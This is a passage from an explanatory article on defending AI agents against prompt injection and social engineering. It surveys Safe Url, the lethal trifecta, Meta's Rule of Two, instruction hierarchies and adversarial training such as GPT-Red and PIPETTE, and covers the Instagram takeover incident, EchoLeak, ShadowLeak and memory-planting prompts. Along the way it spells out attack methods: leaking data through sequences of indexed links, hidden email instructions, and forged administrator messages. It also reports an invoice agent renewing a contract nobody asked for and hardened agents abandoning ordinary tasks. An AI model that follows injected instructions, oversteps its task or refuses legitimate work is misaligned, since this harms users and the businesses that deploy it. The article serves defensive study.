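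A list of trusted websites would help, but OpenAI gives two reasons why it isn't enough. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can route a request through one of them. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them. A trusted site may also accept the stolen data itself. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack from January 2026 on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could contact only listed domains. Anthropic's own service was on the list, so the security firm PromptArmor designed an injection that made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

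Safe Url checks the exact address instead:

1. A crawler, which is a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, builds an index of addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address, software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking. Someone published the address independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
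4. If the address isn't there, the software treats it as unverified. It either blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to do the task, or shows the user what information would leave and asks for confirmation.

These steps don't require knowing whether someone has deceived the agent, but the check can't distinguish a theft from a useful request that happens to contain personal information. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search link that includes the user's city. The user may well want that link, so the app may ask the user to confirm it. The app also asks for confirmation of every link to a website whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

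An agent can also leak information through its choice of public addresses. The Embrace The Red security blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes this weakness and notes that OpenAI acknowledges it. Suppose an attacker's site has 1,000 indexed pages, each standing for a different three-digit number. An agent could reveal a six-digit code by visiting two of them in the right order, and both addresses would pass the check.

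Ayush Paul got a similar trick to work on Claude, as Willison reported in July 2026. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that its search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site of nested links and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following a link for each letter. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links on the pages it opens.

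OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter version of the same idea for people at higher risk, an optional setting that limits outbound requests and, as a result, some useful features. The setting removes live browsing and image retrieval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, which also quotes OpenAI's warning that risk may remain through connected apps or newly discovered techniques. An injection in an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer. Willison praises the setting because its rules don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

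### Designing for a model that attackers can always confuse

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion because he considers language models "inherently confusable". Even if nobody can remove that weakness, developers can make attacks rarer and less harmful. He advises them to assume that a successful attacker could do as much harm as someone with direct access to the agent's tools. He says they should then limit the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules in ordinary software that apply however an attack is worded.

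He finds one such rule "attractively simple". The rule, which came from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the shop, the agent would lose the power to change Mara's address as soon as it opened a stranger's attachment. The hidden instruction would then fail even if the agent tried to follow it, and the shop wouldn't need the provenance tags that CaMeL attaches to each value.

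The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports, however, that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". On a strict reading, an agent that had read tickets from 40 customers would keep only the permissions that all 40 share, which might be none. It could still summarise the tickets for an employee, but it couldn't update the accounts of customers who had written in with a new address.

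David C accepts that limits won't make every application safe. He says that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. He cites SQL injection as a warning, because websites spread faster than the safeguards against it and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Someone who connects an agent to a collection of tools at home can't rely on OpenAI or the shop's developers for help. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule they can apply themselves. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot.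 The companies usually fixed it by blocking the route through which the data left.

Willison distrusts products that claim to block, say, 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. The arithmetic supports him when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Completely removing one of the three capabilities blocks the theft however many times the attacker tries, but Safe Url's leaks show that complete removal can be hard.

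The trifecta covers only stolen data, so it wouldn't flag an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
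- C: it can change state (for example, alter a record) or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that manages email. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the agent to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A developer can stop this attack by removing any one of the properties.

| Property removed | How the email agent then works | Why the theft fails |
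|---|---|---|
| A | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never enters the context |
| B | It runs in a test environment without the user's real data | The agent has nothing private to send |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The data doesn't reach the attacker |

The first two options remove most of an email assistant's usefulness, because under the first it ignores mail from strangers and under the second it can't see the inbox. The third keeps most of its usefulness, which fits Willison's view that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to remove. The first option also assumes that the agent knows who sent a message, but a fraudster who takes over a close friend's account would count as a trusted sender.

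An agent can change its pair of properties partway through a task. Meta's example is an agent that first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An instruction picked up on the web may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Starting a new session with an empty context also resets the rule. This is less reliable for an agent that keeps notes between sessions, because an attacker's text could survive in the notes.

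Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive, and a mistake would undo the protection.

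If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent shouldn't act without supervision by a person or some other reliable means of validation. The shop's support agent needs all three in almost every conversation, because it reads messages from strangers, has access to accounts and can change them. The rule therefore requires the shop to supervise the agent but doesn't specify which address changes to approve. Human supervision can also be weak. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command placed among the agent's requests for approval.

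### A refund agent with a $50 cap

A limit on money shows more exactly what containment achieves. Suppose the web shop lets its support agent give refunds, and software outside the model caps the total at $50 per account. A fraudster who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken can then get at most $50 through one account, whether the claim arrives in the chat, in an attachment or in a message from a fake colleague. The software has to count refunds across the account's whole history, or the fraudster could repeat the claim in a new conversation.

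Now suppose he has 1,000 accounts under false names. If the story works every time, he gets $50,000, and every $50 payment is within the cap.

A model that is harder to fool reduces the loss, but repeated attempts can undo much of that reduction. If the story works on 10% of attempts and the fraudster tries once per account, the expected loss is $5,000. If he tries up to ten times per account and the attempts are independent, his chance of getting a given account's refund is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the expected loss rises to about $32,600.

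The cap therefore depends on an identity check. The shop doesn't need each customer's full identity, but it must stop one person from cheaply opening a thousand accounts. It could, for instance, accept each payment card for only one account. The fraud becomes unprofitable once an extra account costs more than the $50 it can bring in.

The shop could also cap refunds for all customers together at $2,000 a day. That limit would hold even if every account were false. But the fraudster could use it up with 40 refunds in the morning, after which honest customers would have to wait or go to a human worker. The $50 cap also affects honest customers, because the agent can't fully refund someone whose $120 coffee machine arrived broken.

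### Are deceived agents like deceived people?

The comparison with human staff has drawn criticism. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which discussed the security of its browser agent, likened prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a report by the technology news site The Decoder, calls this comparison misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Companies can train people to recognise scams, but only the developer can repair the model. The Decoder therefore accuses OpenAI of shifting responsibility onto users, or at least of suggesting that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because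 people do too.

OpenAI can concede that the causes differ and still keep the argument it made three months later. A refund limit works the same way whether the person or program issuing the refund was tired, trusting or unable to tell data from instructions. In the March post, OpenAI also asks developers to build the limits. This answers only part of the complaint about responsibility, because Safe Url still passes some decisions to the user, and OpenAI advised Atlas users to check confirmation requests carefully.

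The difference in cause does affect how tight the limits should be. A story that fools one support worker may not fool the next, but copies of a model share their weaknesses. If a message works on half of all attempts against one copy, an attacker can expect about the same success rate against the others and can send it to thousands of them in a day. A cap that is adequate for 20 workers who make separate mistakes could be far too loose for an agent handling every conversation. People can also be held accountable in ways that an AI system can't. Willison says he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

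### Harmful actions that the agent needs to be able to take

Containment works best when the agent doesn't need the dangerous capability for its job. An agent that summarises tickets doesn't need to change accounts, and one that researches holidays rarely needs to send private data to an unknown address. Removing such a capability barely reduces the agent's usefulness and protects against every kind of deception, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Limits also work well against losses that add up, such as refunds, as long as the software doesn't count one person as several.

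Limits on what an agent can do help less when the harmful action and the useful one are the same. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives an example with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier may be approved and the amount may be within the payment limit, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

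A false invoice for a plausible amount is harder to defend against, because paying invoices is the agent's task. The payment limit caps the loss on each invoice, but the company still relies on a person or system to spot false invoices within that limit. A lower limit would reduce the loss but send more genuine invoices to human staff.

Some harms also have no natural unit on which to set a limit. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records, and that a disclosure can't always be reversed. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't aim to prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer. But a manager who acts on a summary distorted by an injection could make an expensive mistake even if the agent never called a dangerous tool.

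The shop also can't stop the agent from changing recovery addresses like Mara's, since customers do lose access to their mailboxes. A cap of one change per account wouldn't help her, because a single change is enough to take the account over. The shop could instead hold each new address for 48 hours, notify the old mailbox and let Mara cancel, so that the agent could start a takeover but not finish one. This would reduce what OpenAI's guide calls the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is needed.

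The delay would apply to the stranger in the chat, the hidden instruction, the fake colleague and the fraudster on the phone. In the first three attacks, the notice would probably surprise Mara and she would cancel. In the fourth, she is expecting it, and the caller may have told her to ignore it. A customer who really has lost her old mailbox would have to wait two days. She would also never see the notice, so she couldn't cancel a request that came from an impostor.

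## The case for training the model to resist manipulation

An alert employee might help Mara where the 48-hour delay fails. He would wonder why she suddenly wanted to move her account to a "protected" address, and he would ask whether someone had phoned her. Supporters of training want the agent to be suspicious in the same way. In its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI says it wants people to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

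Training is attractive because good judgement would work against every kind of attack without blocking honest customers. A refund cap applies equally to real and invented claims for a broken coffee machine, while a model that could tell them apart would pay only the real ones. OpenAI also uses controls such as Safe Url, so it doesn't go as far as the view that a capable, well-trained model needs little else.

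General capability doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model that hasn't been trained to resist manipulation. In a large public competition to hijack agents, with results published in March 2026, capability and resistance to attack were only weakly correlated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was highly capable but also highly vulnerable.

### Ranking instructions by who gave them

One method trains the model to follow the instruction from the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI researchers introduced this idea, called an instruction hierarchy, in 2024. The current version ranks the model provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, the user's request and, last, the results of tool calls.

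*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. For each instruction, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that instruction. If none do, it ignores the instruction and keeps them all. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model refuses the user.

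IH-Challenge is a public set of tasks for teaching this rule by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that score well. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed the high-ranked instruction. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi", so a failure usually means that the model ranked the instructions wrongly. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes the lower-ranked message. It tries a message on the model in training, gets the score and revises, up to a fixed number of tries.

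A model could also score well by refusing every request that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the password isn't confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score in conversations about sensitive subjects fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Training on the full set of tasks raised the average resistance of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Most of those tests measured direct attacks, in which a user tries to override a rule set by someone of higher rank. Resistance to injections also rose, from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The internal test used a fixed list of attacks, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model would resist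 an attacker who keeps trying new ones. Training also slightly reduced the model's performance on everyday questions, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

### What a ranking does for Mara

The hidden line in the ticket attachment has the lowest rank because it arrives as a tool result. But a literal reading of the rule doesn't exclude it, since an agent could summarise the tickets and also change Mara's address. Training has to teach the model that an unrelated request in a document carries no authority. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the original 2024 training covered lower-ranked requests for unrelated tasks. The model must also notice that the line came from a tool, but Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh the tag around it.

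The stranger in the support chat already ranks as a user, so the model has a reason to obey him if no higher-ranked instruction forbids the address change. The developer could add a rule that only an account's verified owner may change its address, and a well-trained model would follow it however hard the stranger argued. But the model would still need information from his login to know whether he was the verified owner, which the ranking can't provide.

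An impersonator claims a rank he doesn't have. The crudest way is to type a fake system message that grants him authority. Guo and colleagues tested this trick without using it in training, and the trained model resisted it much better than the original did. The real markers in the context contradict a fake system message, but not a fake colleague's message that Mara has passed the identity check. If the shop gives staff messages the user's rank, the fake colleague's message has that rank as soon as it arrives through the staff channel.

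When the fraudster phones Mara instead, the request comes to the agent from the user, so the ranking gives no reason to demote it. The agent could protect her only by judging the request itself, as the alert employee would.

### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, a practice called red-teaming, and then train it on the attacks that worked, so they don't need a rule that covers every case. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the company was investing heavily in automating this work to stay ahead of attackers.

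OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator and see what the agent would do, along with the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. One successful attack used an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

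Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger version, in which the attacker and several defending models improve together. Applied to a web-browsing task, one round of training works as follows:

1. The training software chooses a task, such as comparing hotel prices, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses what the attacker may alter, such as the text of one web page, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
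3. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it is satisfied or has run out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the limits, for example by altering something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The software puts the final text on the page, and the defender continues its task from there.
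6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. The software updates both models, so that each becomes more likely to repeat what earned it a reward.

The defender also has to compare the hotel prices, so it can't do well by giving up. As it learns to resist one trick, the attacker has to find another. In OpenAI's runs, the attacker began with blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to imitate the defender's reasoning. It planted what looked like the defender's private notes in a search result, and the defender continued from them as if it had written them. Ye and colleagues measured this confusion about roles.

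OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is a demanding test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, compares it with human attackers in scenarios from a 2025 injection competition. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and people found one in 13%. The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test:

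| Kind of attack | Test | Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-Red's attacks in settings kept out of training | 0.05% |
| Direct | Text that imitates the model's reasoning | 4.1% (94.8% against GPT-5.1) |
| Injection | Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Injection | New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios, with no safeguards outside the model | Under 4% |
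| Injection | Strong attacks, datasets and a whole field of work kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

The 0.05% is an average over single attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The last row of the table is probably a better guide to attacks that nobody has anticipated. For one of those tests, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept coding tasks out of training. These attacks are harder to resist than most that an agent would meet, so the rates overstate everyday risk, but a skilled attacker will also pick strong attacks.

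All these figures come from the company that sells the model, and in most of the tests the company's own attacker wrote the attacks. None of the figures measures fraud against the user. They are also weak evidence about an impersonator who builds trust over a long conversation, as in the scripts that began with $50 for parking, because GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, according to Wallace and colleagues.

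However, GPT-Red can impersonate people. OpenAI set it against an Andon Labs agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows how much harm a false claim about the sender can do when the agent has no way to check it, although it isn't a result for GPT-5.6.

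### The same attack thousands of times

Adversarial training can teach a model only about the attacks that the attacker finds, and an automated attacker may find one trick and reuse it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a stronger defence. It ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

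The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection. They then attacked both copies on 40 different tasks, using three attack methods that neither copy had met. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two ways of training. One rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The other taught it to copy the actions it takes when there is no injection. They also built a third attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique that isn't yet in its collection. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attack methods hijacked:

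| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, writes that agents trained on the larger collection "came out easier to hijack", meaning easier than agents trained on the smaller one. The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training made an agent worse than it would have been without it.

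The two published tools differ widely only in the first row. In the other rows they differ by one or two tasks, and with Llama the two collections were similar in size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Zorz also notes that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates would be lower on a random sample of tasks.

He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the tools kept generating similar attacks. To test this, they had a language model identify the techniques in each collection and score, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.6. PIPETTE-Red also had the largest collection for both models and gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups,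 so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The evidence that repetition is the cause is still incomplete, because nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgements. The researchers also don't claim that lack of variety explains the whole gap.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI independently met the same problem. When they trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and using many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. Before either project, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had rewarded an attacker for variety in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. But variety is hard to reward, because an attacker can earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, as RL-Hammer did. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that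 most injection tools aim for success and don't measure variety.

Some of the hardened agents also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 40.21% to 15.46% after it was trained to imitate examples from RL-Hammer's collection. One likely reason is that it stopped working on a task whenever a document contained something that looked like an instruction.

The full PIPETTE method avoids this loss by training the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. After this training, Llama completed 41.24% of ordinary tasks. With Qwen3-4B under fixed injections, the PIPETTE agent completed 57.86% of users' tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time. The corresponding figures for CaMeL, which restricts the agent from outside, were 37.05%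 and 1.71%.

The second check is useful for an agent that reads strangers' documents. It would make no difference with the stranger in the support chat or with Mara after the phone call, because in both cases the user asked for the address change.

### Attackers who adapt, and what it costs them

A defence that stops fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts, as happened to the filters tested in Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In *PISmith* (2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on a set of agent tasks. The fixed attacks never succeeded, while their trained attacker succeeded 95% of the time.

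An instruction hierarchy doesn't close this gap by itself. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned the hierarchy during its original training. He, Wang and colleagues attacked it on their 40 tasks with two automated searches, which rewrite an injection after each failure and try up to about 250 versions per task. One search succeeded on 50% of the tasks and the other on 92.5%. After PIPETTE training, those rates fell to 5% and 10%, although a more capable attacker or more tries might raise them. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of their improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

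Defenders of training reply that it doesn't have to stop every attack. In its Atlas post, OpenAI says it aims to keep raising the cost of exploiting an agent. A test with human attackers supports this. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to try to make GPT-5-Mini break its high-priority instructions. Successful attackers split a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attacks were direct, and the attackers could refine them as often as they liked.

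Attackers broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task. With the trained model they broke 11.7%, although they averaged 52 attempts per task. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations, cut the share to 7.1%, with an average of 43 attempts per task. That is about 91 attempts per broken task for the original model, 448 for the trained one and 607 with the monitor.

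Whether a fivefold increase is enough depends on what a success is worth to the attacker. If an automated attempt costs one cent, breaking a task costs 91 cents before training and about $4.50 afterwards. A fraudster who expects to make $2 from each victim would give up, but one who expects $200 would hardly be affected. The shop can raise the cost further by blocking accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests.

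An attacker may also have to develop an attack only once. GPT-Red worked out its attack on a simulated vending machine before using it on the real one, and a fraudster with his own copy of an agent could do the same without alerting anybody. If the attack works on every agent that uses the same model, he can use it on thousands of victims with little extra effort. The developer has to find the attack and retrain the model before he reaches many of them. OpenAI has an advantage over the fraudster because its own attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, but users still depend on how quickly the company releases the retrained model.

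## Do the three kinds of attack lead to different harmful actions?

A developer who can't retrain the model before each new attack spreads can still guard the few actions that do serious damage. This is most attractive if direct attacks, injections and social engineering all lead to the same harmful actions, because one good check on each action might then replace three separate defences. If social engineering mostly leads to fraudulent payments and injections mostly leak files, a company would need to know which attacks it faces before deciding what to guard.

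Recorded cases are better evidence on this question than Mara's case, which can't settle it because it is an invented example in which every attacker wants the same thing. Recorded cases also show whose privileges the agent used and what would have stopped it. These details matter because two attacks can end in the same action and still need different checks.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending its AI support assistant, which would be able to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. By the end of May, hackers were sharing videos on Telegram of themselves using the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

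Krebs on Security (2026) describes one of these videos. The attacker made his connection appear to come from near the owner's home town, began a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. He asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let him choose a new password.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, users could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link, but the system didn't check that the address they gave was the one on the account. Meta maintains that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code.

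The attackers had no authority to reset these accounts, so they used Meta's. Its recovery system could send an account's reset link to an address the owner had never used, and the assistant let strangers request one. The assistant was a confused deputy because it used Meta's authority on behalf of people who had none. The harmful action was giving them access to the accounts. Checking the requested address against the one on file would have prevented this, and Meta says it will fix that check before it relaunches the tool. Owners who have lost access to their old mailbox will then need another way to recover their accounts.

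A more suspicious model would have been a weaker remedy, because an owner who is locked out could send the same message.

The attackers also claimed to own the accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Their faked location supported the claim, and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that the assistant seems to have relied on location when deciding whom to help. The case therefore counts as both a direct attack and social engineering of the agent. In an interview with Krebs on Security, threat researcher Ian Goldin compared it to fraudsters talking human support staff into giving them access.

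It is unclear how much the lie contributed to the takeovers. If Meta's account is right, the software would have accepted a new address regardless of how convincing the story was. In that case, the takeovers are strong evidence of the harm a missing authorisation check can allow, but they provide little evidence that impersonators can persuade a model.

Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May. The same day, it disabled the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links, and it later required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta noticed it.

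*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article in the newsletter *this week in security*, treats 20,225 accounts as a minimum, but Meta's letter calls the 37 accounts in Nebraska a maximum because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the national total.

It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. The Next Web reported that users were still losing accounts on 2 June, a day after a Meta spokesman said the company had fixed the problem. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports a claim from Telegram that Meta had only removed a button and that the faulty system could still be reached by other means. Meta contradicts this in its letter, saying it took the vulnerable code out of service on 31 May. Some later victims may have lost their passwords before the fix.

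### Did two-factor authentication protect accounts?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Security researchers cited by Engadget said the hackers could take over accounts even with this protection. Android Authority reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known software researcher, said she had lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication switched on.

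Meta says that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on accounts with this kind of protection. Their admission supports Meta's claim, because people advertising stolen accounts had good reason to exaggerate what they could do.

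Some of the confusion may come from the one-time code. A code emailed during a password reset replaces the forgotten password, and an account with two-factor authentication would then ask for another proof of identity. But Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication.

Two-factor authentication therefore probably stopped this attack on most accounts that had it. The figure of 20,225 can't be used to test this, because Meta counted only accounts without it. Wong's loss remains unexplained, and someone may have got into her account another way.

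This protection worked after the assistant had made its mistake. The attacker had a valid new password but couldn't use it without the owner's phone. Advocates of limiting what a deceived agent can do hope for this kind of outcome, and it didn't depend on recognising the attack.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's work.

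An attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. Later, the employee asked Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

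Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injections but missed the email, which seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. A rule stopped the app from loading images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service, so the researchers sent the request through that service.

Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so its access controls worked. The harmful action was disclosing information to an outsider who couldn't log in. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the researchers had it write an answer that an app would display.

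Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and strictly limiting what the app may load. If the app had refused to load any outside image, including through Microsoft's own services, the automatic leak would have failed no matter how well the email had misled Copilot. A link in the answer could still have leaked the data if the employee clicked it.

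Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to take data from a production system, but the only known attackers were the researchers who found the flaw. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. In the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none".

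CISA made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, and victims would have had little to report. The email told Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have seen a broken image at most. The assurance that nobody else used the flaw therefore depends mainly on what Microsoft could see in its records.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that had the same outcome. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect private data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) treats EchoLeak as another case of the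 lethal trifecta.

These similar cases could mean that injections naturally lead to disclosures, or they could reflect that disclosures are convenient to demonstrate. Researchers can prove a leak without harming anyone by stealing a made-up secret from their own account. They need more preparation to show safely that an agent will pay a stranger or delete a company's files.

### Planted memories that act later

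Some assistants keep notes between conversations, such as which airline a user prefers. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence conversations weeks later.

Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to do this for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to alter an assistant's memory. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

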